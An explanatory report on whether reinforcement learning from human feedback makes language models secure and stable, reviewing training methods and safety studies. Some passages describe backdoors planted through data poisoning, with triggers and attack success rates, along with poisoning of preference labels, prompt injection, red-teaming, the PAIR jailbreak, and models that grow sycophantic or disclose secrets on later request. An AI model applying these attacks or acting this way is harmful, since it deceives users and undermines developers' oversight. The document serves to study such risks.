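# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to make language model outputs secure and stable

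## How human feedback trains a language model, and what secure and stable mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Chatbot developers use RLHF to make answers more helpful and less harmful. It also has a reputation for making outputs steadier and harder for an attacker to corrupt through data. Testing that reputation requires knowing what the training changes in a model and distinguishing "secure" from "stable", which are easily confused.

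Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots from people's choices between short video clips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to a language model (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues developed it into the three-stage procedure used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT and, with small changes, ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

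The term RLHF has since broadened. Here it means any training that pushes a model towards outputs that score well on a signal learned from human judgements, including methods that use no reinforcement learning.

### From raw text to preference pairs

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI made from Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives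 the dates of his two terms and stops.

A base model also learns much that nobody wants it to repeat. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it half the time. The training that follows pretraining largely selects among behaviours the model can already produce.

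The second stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for this stage. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, since each update makes the next token of the example answer more probable. SFT shows the model only good answers and has no way to mark an answer as bad.

Preference pairs come from people comparing answers that the fine-tuned model wrote to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and did this for about 33,000 prompts. The reason for using comparisons instead of scores is that people could not give absolute scores consistently when Ziegler and colleagues asked for them. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

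The pairs give limited information about what people want. Ouyang's labellers had passed a screening test, yet they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) identifies two further limits. A label records which answer the labeller preferred but not why, and the model being trained generates the answers, so its tendencies shape the data later used to correct it.

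### The reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes, and there are too many for people to read, so developers train a reward model on the pairs to do the scoring. They usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it until its scores predict the human choices.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into ratings:

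$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer, and $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two answers score 2 and 1, then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the predicted probability is $7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

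Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and about 1.31 if they chose the other. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore moves the reward model more than one that agrees with them. The formula contains nothing that separates an honest surprise from a false label.

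Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some of their labellers and tested them on the choices of others. The models predicted the unseen labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. The drop is small, but both figures are far from perfect. The reward model is a substitute for human judgement that is fairly accurate on the kind of answer it has seen, but its accuracy on other kinds is unknown.

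### Optimising the policy

In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here and no new human labels. Their algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes many small updates and restrains how far each one can move the policy. The quantity to maximise is

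$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts from the set $D$ and over the policy's own answers, so the first term is the average score.

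The second term is the KL penalty. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much a given amount of drift reduces the reward. If an answer is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ that answer loses 0.23 points of reward.

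Without the penalty, the method tends to go wrong because the reward model learned from the reference model's answers, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from them. Ziegler and colleagues explain that a policy optimized for a sentiment score without limit would drift into incoherent text. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps answers varied and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones.

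Their paper also makes use of a known result, the exact policy that maximises this objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the score. No finite score makes that factor zero, so in theory bad behaviour already in the model becomes rarer but doesn't disappear.

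Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes out of turning this equation around. If the best policy follows from the rewards, then the rewards can be read off from the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the $Z(x)$ term, which would be very costly to compute, cancels. What remains is a loss that works on preference pairs directly:

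$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

As with the reward model, training averages this over all pairs. The ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, and the other symbols are as above. Training pushes the ratio up for the preferred answer and down for the rejected one. At the start both ratios equal 1, so their logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the predicted preference rises to 80% with $\beta = 1$ but only to 53% with $\beta = 0.1$. With the smaller $\beta$, the policy must move much further from the reference model to fit the same label. A small $\beta$ therefore allows the policy to differ more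 from the reference model in DPO, as it does in PPO.

DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, so it takes much less compute than PPO. Bad labels affect the policy directly in DPO, whereas in PPO they affect the reward model, which then scores answers that no person has labelled.

### Where the feedback comes from

The labels in these formulas don't have to come from humans, and often they don't. Paid labellers are the classic source. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. People make scattered mistakes that tend to average out, but an AI grader makes the same mistake every time, which seems worse if somebody is looking for a mistake to exploit.

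Users are a second source of feedback. Many chat products let them rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or choose the better of two answers shown side by side. The buttons rate a single answer instead of comparing two, but some training methods can use these ratings directly. Developers may train on user feedback or use it only to track quality. Unlike contractors, users are not screened or given instructions for judging answers, and a developer may know very little about them.

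AI graders can also apply written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest documented large-scale case, uses a list of principles that people wrote. A model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles to produce examples for SFT. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a given principle to produce preference pairs, and training continues as usual. Human judgement enters mainly through the principles. A newer variant gives the grader a rubric, a checklist specific to each prompt.

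Verifiable-reward training differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback, although it often uses similar algorithms. A program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against tests, so no preference judgments are needed. Lambert and colleagues named the approach in their 2024 work on Tülu 3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with its R1 model. It suits tasks with a checkable answer, but a program can rarely check in this way whether a reply is insulting or reveals something it should not.

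Current models go through several of these stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of training's energy use, lists the sequence for Olmo 3 Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute: pretraining and its extensions, then SFT, then DPO, then verifiable-reward training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used in the DPO stage. A fixed heuristic produced 125,000, a pipeline with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as judge produced another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 are synthetic multi-turn conversations. The "human feedback" in this stage comes from rules and models that stand in for people.

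Comparing a finished chat model with its base model measures the combined effect of every training stage, so gains credited to RLHF may come from SFT or verifiable rewards. The studies that best isolate the effect of preference training test a model just before and just after that stage. This is possible with open models like Olmo 3, but Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not published their full recipes.

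### Secure is not the same as stable

A model is secure to the extent that it keeps to its intended behaviour when someone tries to change that behaviour. Its stability is how consistent and predictable its answers are in ordinary use, across rewordings of a question, repeated samples from the same prompt, and successive versions of the model.

A model can be stable without being secure. The standard example is a model with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such models in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. The models refused harmful requests almost every time on ordinary prompts, but complied when the prompt contained the trigger. A tester without the trigger could have run thousands of ordinary prompts and reported that the model was stable and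 well behaved.

A model can also be secure but not stable. For example, suppose no hidden instruction or clever argument can push a shop's customer-service model off its task. It might still say that the refund period is 30 days in one conversation and 14 in the next, depending on how the customer phrases the question. Its answers would be of little use even though nobody had attacked it.

The two properties need different tests. Stability can be measured by averaging over ordinary use, while security depends on the worst input that a motivated person can find and on what that person controls. When Rafailov and colleagues call DPO stable, and RLHF with a separate reward model often unstable, they are describing the training process, and a smooth training run is no evidence that the finished model gives consistent answers.

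### Three places where data can be manipulated

Data-centric manipulation means changing a model's behaviour through the data it trains on or reads, without directly editing its code or weights. This can happen in three places, and RLHF relates differently to each.

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in training data. An attacker might do this before RLHF by publishing web pages that end up in a pretraining set, or by slipping examples into a public collection of SFT answers. Developers often take such data from third parties and, as Sanderson and colleagues observe, cannot always verify it. Because RLHF comes after such an attack, it could in principle undo it.

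An attacker can also target the feedback itself. The attacker may be a dishonest labeller, a large group of users who coordinate their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or the publisher of a preference dataset that others download. This is also data poisoning, but here the corrupted data reaches the model through RLHF, and the better the training works, the more closely the model follows the corrupted labels.

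The last is text that the model reads in use. A user may write a prompt designed to get round the model's training, or a web page, e-mail or document that the model processes on someone else's behalf may contain hostile text, which is called prompt injection. RLHF is over by then and the weights do not change, so any protection has to come from behaviour the model learned in training, applied to text that its designers may never have anticipated.

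Studies of poisoning often use both the number of poisoned examples and the poison rate, which is the share of a training set that is poisoned. The rate can mislead if it is unclear which examples it is a share of. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed it refusing a harmful request, and they calculated their poison rate from the refusals only. Their rate of 2% therefore means 90 poisoned examples, or under 0.4% of all the fine-tuning examples.

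The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim D_{\mathrm{eval}}}\big[\pi(T(x)) \in B\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{eval}}$ is a set of test prompts, $T(x)$ is a prompt with the trigger added, $\pi(T(x))$ is the model's answer, and $B$ is the set of answers that count as a success for the attacker. After SFT and before any preference training, those 90 examples were enough for a rate above 90%, while the rate on prompts without the trigger stayed near zero. Both rates are needed to identify a backdoor, because a model that complies with every harmful request would also score 100% with the trigger, despite having no backdoor.

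## The view that human feedback makes outputs safer and steadier

People who think RLHF makes outputs safer usually start by contrasting it with imitation. From example answers, a model learns what a careful assistant sounds like. From preferences, it also learns which of its own answers are worse, on far more prompts than anyone could write example answers for. If that correction generalises, the model should cause less harm and behave more predictably on prompts its developers never saw.

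### What preferences add to imitation

Judging an answer takes less skill than writing one. A labeller who could not write a tactful reply to someone in distress can often pick the more tactful of two. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to help most where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". People's sense of whether a reply is insulting or manipulative seems to be an intuition of this kind.

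Preference training also corrects the model's own writing. During SFT a model always continues text that somebody else wrote well. In use it continues its own text, including any early mistakes, which SFT did not train it to do. PPO trains on the policy's own answers, so it penalises the mistakes that this model tends to make. DPO shares part of this advantage if the pairs come from the model itself or a closely related one. About once a week, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons of the newest policy's answers, updated the reward model and trained the policy again. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models significantly better.

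Models can also learn from rejected answers. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) ran an automatic toxicity detector over a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic. It rated 5.7% of the preferred answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. A model trained to imitate the preferred answers therefore copies some toxic ones. Training on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers moves the model away from whatever is more common among the rejected ones. Toxicity in the models they tested rose slightly after SFT and fell after PPO or DPO, though the changes were small enough to be noise.

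Finally, a reward model allows a limited number of labels to guide training on many prompts, and the extra training takes relatively little computation. Ouyang and colleagues report that PPO training of their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for pretraining. They also noticed that the model followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about code, although both were a tiny part of the fine-tuning data. They did not measure this systematically, but the optimistic view depends on this sort of generalisation.

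### The founding results

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the base model they made it from. When both models had 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the prompt contained all the information needed, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

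The toxicity result is less impressive. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training seems to have made the model better at following instructions about tone, including instructions to be toxic. Human raters judged the model trained only with SFT the least toxic, but labellers liked its answers least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many were very short or degenerate. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias.

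Bai and colleagues collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas InstructGPT's labellers did not collect data specifically on harm. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful reply. The two goals conflict, and a reward model trained on only one did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other, presumably because a flat refusal is harmless but useless. Reward models trained on both datasets could reward help with ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones.

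Models that Bai and colleagues trained for helpfulness alone were far easier to red-team than models they trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which were still very helpful. This is good evidence that preference training can make a model less harmful, and equally good evidence that the protection comes from what the labellers were asked to judge, since the same method without the harmlessness data did not provide it.

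Bai and colleagues also found that their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on standard language tests after RLHF, while their small models did worse.

The researchers were more cautious about how far the reward could be trusted. They split the preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, so some of the apparent progress came from quirks of a single reward model. Larger reward models were less prone to this problem.

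Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, put the safety claim under more pressure. They paid 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly and collected 38,961 attempts. Behind the assistant was one of four kinds of model, each in three sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters:

- a plain language model
- a model with a prompt full of examples of good conduct
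- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 answers and kept the two that a reward model rated least harmful
- an RLHF model, which learned from the same reward model's scores

Ganguli and colleagues conclude that RLHF models become harder to red-team as they grow, while the other kinds of model show no trend. They find this trend when they score the worst answer in each conversation with the reward model, but RLHF had trained the policy to do well on that same score. The crowdworkers' own ratings of their attacks' success showed no clear trend with size. Reviewers who read a sample of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded, so those ratings are noisy and don't rule out the trend, but the result is still weaker than it sounds in the abstract.

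Rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack overall, though their answers tended to be evasive, and at the largest size their harmlessness score was no different from that of RLHF. Filtering answers with a reward model protected the assistant about as well as using the reward model to train it. Most of the protection seems to have come from the stored human judgements, and reinforcement learning mainly reduced the computation needed to apply them, since the trained model doesn't have to write 16 answers to every prompt. Neither method stopped every attack. In informal testing, Ganguli's team also found a class of role-play attacks that exploited the RLHF model's helpfulness and that the collected data did not contain.

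### From crowd labels to written principles

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let their crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant. Ganguli and colleagues, also at Anthropic, did the same because they considered the concept complex and subjective. The resulting standard is an average of the workers' individual standards, and it isn't written down anywhere.

Developers have since moved towards standards that people can read. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early step, replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from an AI grader. In January 2026 Anthropic published "Claude's new constitution", which it uses in training. The document replaces an earlier list of standalone principles with explanations of why the model should act as described, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI publishes a similar description of intended behaviour, the Model Spec. The October 2026 revision,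 "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI", organises the guidance around five values and drops much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI says it is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

In the optimistic view, a written standard removes a weakness of the 2022 work. It doesn't change with the labeller's mood or background, and critics can argue with it. But a person or an AI grader still has to judge whether a particular answer fits the text, and an AI grader's mistakes will tend to be systematic.

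### Evidence from newer models

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained two open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They trained each model on the same safety prompts in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitated examples of safe reasoning from the STAR-1 dataset. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and an existing reward model scored them.

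Both models scored higher after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on both safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses risky requests, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.26 before safety training, 0.59 after SFT and 0.66 after reinforcement learning. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B were 0.40, 0.51 and 0.58. On AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, reinforcement learning beat SFT by only 0.02 for the DeepSeek model and 0.03 for Qwen3.

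Jia and colleagues put more weight on consistency than on the size of the lead. SFT on a different dataset, SafeChain, left the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score unchanged and cut Qwen3's from 0.73 to 0.49, so the benefit of SFT depended heavily on the examples. This is a fair point against SFT, but the main comparison used several SFT datasets and only one reward model, and a worse reward model might have made reinforcement learning look just as inconsistent.

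The researchers also made a measurement that bears on steadiness. They calculated the entropy of the DeepSeek model's next-word predictions at words such as "wait" and "but", where a chain of thought may change direction. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain how to continue. On unsafe prompts the average fell from 0.24 to 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. On hard mathematics problems it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. The model therefore became more certain how to respond to harmful requests while still considering alternatives on problems where that is useful. These results don't directly show whether it would give the same answer to a reworded question.

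The safety scores also need careful interpretation, because a model that refused everything would get full marks on AIR-Bench. AttaQ's scores come from another reward model, so a model trained on preferences is again grading the results of preference training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a sensible precaution against this problem by using Qwen 3 32B to score models trained on GPT-5 mini's judgements, and vice versa, so that models do not score higher for learning one grader's quirks. Jia and colleagues also did not test targeted attacks or any model above 8 billion parameters.

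Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did check for needless refusals in *AlphaAlign*. Their method rewards the policy for refusing harmful requests and penalizes it for refusing harmless ones. A program identifies refusals by matching answers against stock phrases, then compares the result with a label on the prompt. On harmless prompts, a reward model adds a bonus for answers that are more helpful than average. The policy must write down its reasoning about safety before answering, but the method doesn't score the content of that reasoning.

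PAIR is an automated attack that rewrites a harmful request until the model complies. Fewer than 200 training steps cut its success rate against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, from 67.7% to 4.6%. Accuracy on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones rose from 88.9% to 91.3%. A baseline that taught the model generic refusals cut PAIR's success rate to 11.5% but lowered accuracy on the harmless questions to 86.5%.

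The gains were uneven. On the 7-billion-parameter version, generic refusals stopped PAIR equally well, and AlphaAlign's advantage over them was mainly that it refused fewer harmless questions, though still more than the original model did. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B lost 8.3 points on a school mathematics test.

*AlphaAlign* supports the claim that reinforcement learning can teach safety better than imitation. Its support for *human feedback* is weaker, because the safety part of the reward comes from a program that checks a label, which this report classes as verifiable-reward training. This check works because the program only has to recognise a refusal, not judge whether an answer is harmful.

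The Allen Institute released checkpoints from every stage of Olmo 3's training, and the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), includes safety tests after SFT, after DPO and at the end. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on two further benchmarks. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for the ordinary chat branch (Instruct) and the reasoning branch (Think).

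| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from SFT. DPO raised the share of unsafe answers in both branches. The verifiable-reward training that followed lowered it again on SORRY-Bench, but neither final model was as safe as the Instruct model was after SFT. The drop from 39.0% to 3.9% between the base model and the finished one therefore doesn't measure the effect of RLHF.

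This result counts against the optimistic view but may not refute it. The stages used different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of DPO. Most of the pairs in the Instruct branch's DPO stage came from a fixed heuristic or a GPT-4.1 judge, and pairs that mainly reward better general answers could easily remove some refusals. *SURE* (2026) found the opposite with a process designed around safety. It applied DPO after SFT in three successive cycles, and DPO improved safety more than SFT did in all three models tested, with a maximum gain of 10.6%. As in Bai's experiments, the content of the preferences seems to matter more than the use of preference training itself.

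### RLHF on lists of data-security defences

Surveys of the field make the stronger claim that RLHF protects a model against manipulation through data. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists RLHF among "current defense strategies", alongside adversarial training, data cleaning, output guardrails, data augmentation and defences for systems that retrieve documents or use tools. For high-stakes uses such as healthcare and finance, it recommends combining data cleaning, guardrails and RLHF.

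The survey's details are much more modest. Its overview diagram pairs RLHF and data augmentation with hallucination and bias, and data cleaning with poisoning. Its comparison tables pair RLHF with hallucination alone. Chen and colleagues count hallucination as a data-security risk because noisy or contaminated training data can cause it. But a model that invents a fact when nobody is attacking it has a reliability problem, and fixing that doesn't show that the model can withstand an attacker.

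The evidence listed under RLHF has the same limitation. The survey cites studies of data cleaning and output guardrails that measured attack success rates, but for RLHF it cites Ouyang and colleagues, who measured human preferences, and the early work on Atari games and simulated robots, which measured reward. It also cites RLHF-V, in which people correct the invented parts of a model's image descriptions and a variant of DPO trains the model on the corrections. Chen and colleagues call RLHF-V a reliability method "rather than a standalone defense against jailbreaks, prompt injection, or data poisoning", and the same could be said of the other two works.

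### Five tests of trustworthiness

Li and colleagues tested the general claim more directly than any of the studies above. They used four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters (three Pythia models and one Llama) and about 100,000 preference pairs from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the fine-tuned model, and measured five aspects of behaviour at every stage.

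| Aspect | What the test counted | Change after RLHF | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | most toxic of five continuations of a provocative text | no clear change | small rise in SFT, small fall in PPO and DPO |
| Stereotypes | agreement with biased statements | up 150% | SFT |
| Ethics | immoral acts the model failed to call wrong | down from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then PPO and DPO |
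| Truthfulness | correct choices on TruthfulQA | down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | secrets repeated after a request to keep them | up 12% | PPO and DPO |

Only ethics clearly improved. Li and colleagues attribute the other results to the data. General-purpose preference data rewards answers that people like, and nobody selected these pairs for truthfulness or privacy. They think the helpfulness examples taught the models to agree with users, a tendency known as sycophancy, which would explain why the models endorsed stereotypes. For privacy, they similarly suggest that the pairs taught the models to comply with the latest request, even when an earlier one had asked for secrecy. That habit would also be harmful when later text comes from an attacker.

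To check the explanation, Li and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for more, without retraining the model. They picked out examples they expected to do harm, and the estimates mostly matched their expectations. In one example, the answer to a question about blonde people described some stereotypes as well founded. In principle, a developer could use these estimates to remove bad pairs before training.

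Two of the tests are hard to interpret because of how they are scored. In the stereotype test, the model says whether it agrees with a biased statement, and each "yes" counts against it. In the ethics test, the model says whether an act is against human morality, and each "no" counts against it because every act described is immoral. A model that had only become more inclined to say "yes" would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. Some of the improvement in ethics, the only clear improvement, may come from the same agreeableness that Li and colleagues blame for the largest deterioration, which was in stereotype bias.

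The fall in truthfulness also conflicts with the earlier studies. Bai and colleagues used data from the same collection and also scored multiple-choice answers to TruthfulQA, yet found that RLHF improved the scores of large models, and that the improvement grew with model size. Li and colleagues expect their results to hold for larger models, but they tested none above 7 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues' smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, also did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size, which suggests that size matters. The training methods also differed. Bai and colleagues skipped the step of imitating preferred answers, which caused most of the loss in Li and colleagues' experiments. RLHF may reduce truthfulness in small models and increase it in large ones, or the loss may come mainly from the imitation step rather than the preference training that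 follows.

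## The view that it suppresses bad outputs without removing them

When a model appears to stop giving bad answers, it may have lost the ability to write them, or it may still be able to but rarely do so. The two cases look much the same in ordinary use. The difference matters once an attacker or an accident makes the bad answers likely again.

Many researchers think RLHF leaves a model's ability to produce harmful content in place. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that this ability comes from pretraining, that safety training only makes harmful content less likely to appear, and that a suitable trigger can bring it back. Some of the support comes from research on verifiable-reward training, which found that reinforcement learning changed how models used reasoning skills they already had. Extending that result to refusals is an inference, but the RLHF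 objective also supports this view.

### The best policy under the KL penalty

The formula for the ideal policy, on which DPO relies, takes only a few lines to derive. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective, written here for a single prompt as one average over the policy's own answers:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

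Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

For a single prompt, the formula for the ideal policy is $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta = \log \pi^*(y) + \log Z$, so the quantity to minimise is

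$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the reward model scores the good one 2 points higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, training divides the odds of the bad answer by $e^{2/0.5} = e^4$, or about 55, which lowers its probability but not to zero. A bad answer that the reference model gave 1% of the time falls to about 0.02%, and one that it gave 90% of the time falls only to about 14%.

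The fact that the probability never reaches zero is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a language model normally gives some tiny probability to every possible text, even if its training data contained nothing objectionable. The exponential can also shrink a probability greatly. At $\beta = 0.1$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for most of their experiments, the same reward gap would reduce the probability of the 90% answer to about two in a hundred million.

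RLHF makes a bad answer less common only if the reward model scores it lower than a good one. And if the prompts used in RLHF never bring out a behaviour, the reward model can't penalise it, which would help to explain why some backdoors survive RLHF.

Real training also does not reach the exact optimum, so the formula is best taken as a guide to what the objective rewards. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference model.

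### Why context might bring a behaviour back

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as evidence, and the trained policy as the posterior. If training can make a behaviour less likely by supplying evidence, a prompt might make it more likely in the same way.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

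$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is small in a well-trained model. Once the model has read a prompt $s$, the odds of the ill-behaved component become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

By Bayes' rule, a prompt shifts the weight towards the ill-behaved component if that component would be much more likely than the well-behaved one to write it. Suppose the odds of bad behaviour start at 1 to 99 and each piece of context triples them. Five pieces multiply the odds by $3^5 = 243$, raising them to 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%.

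Suppose training had first cut the weight from 1% to 0.02%, as in the example above. The attacker would then need nine pieces of context to get past 71%. A 55-fold reduction costs the attacker four more pieces, because the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. The theorem has the same logarithmic form. It guarantees a successful prompt with a length, in sentences, of

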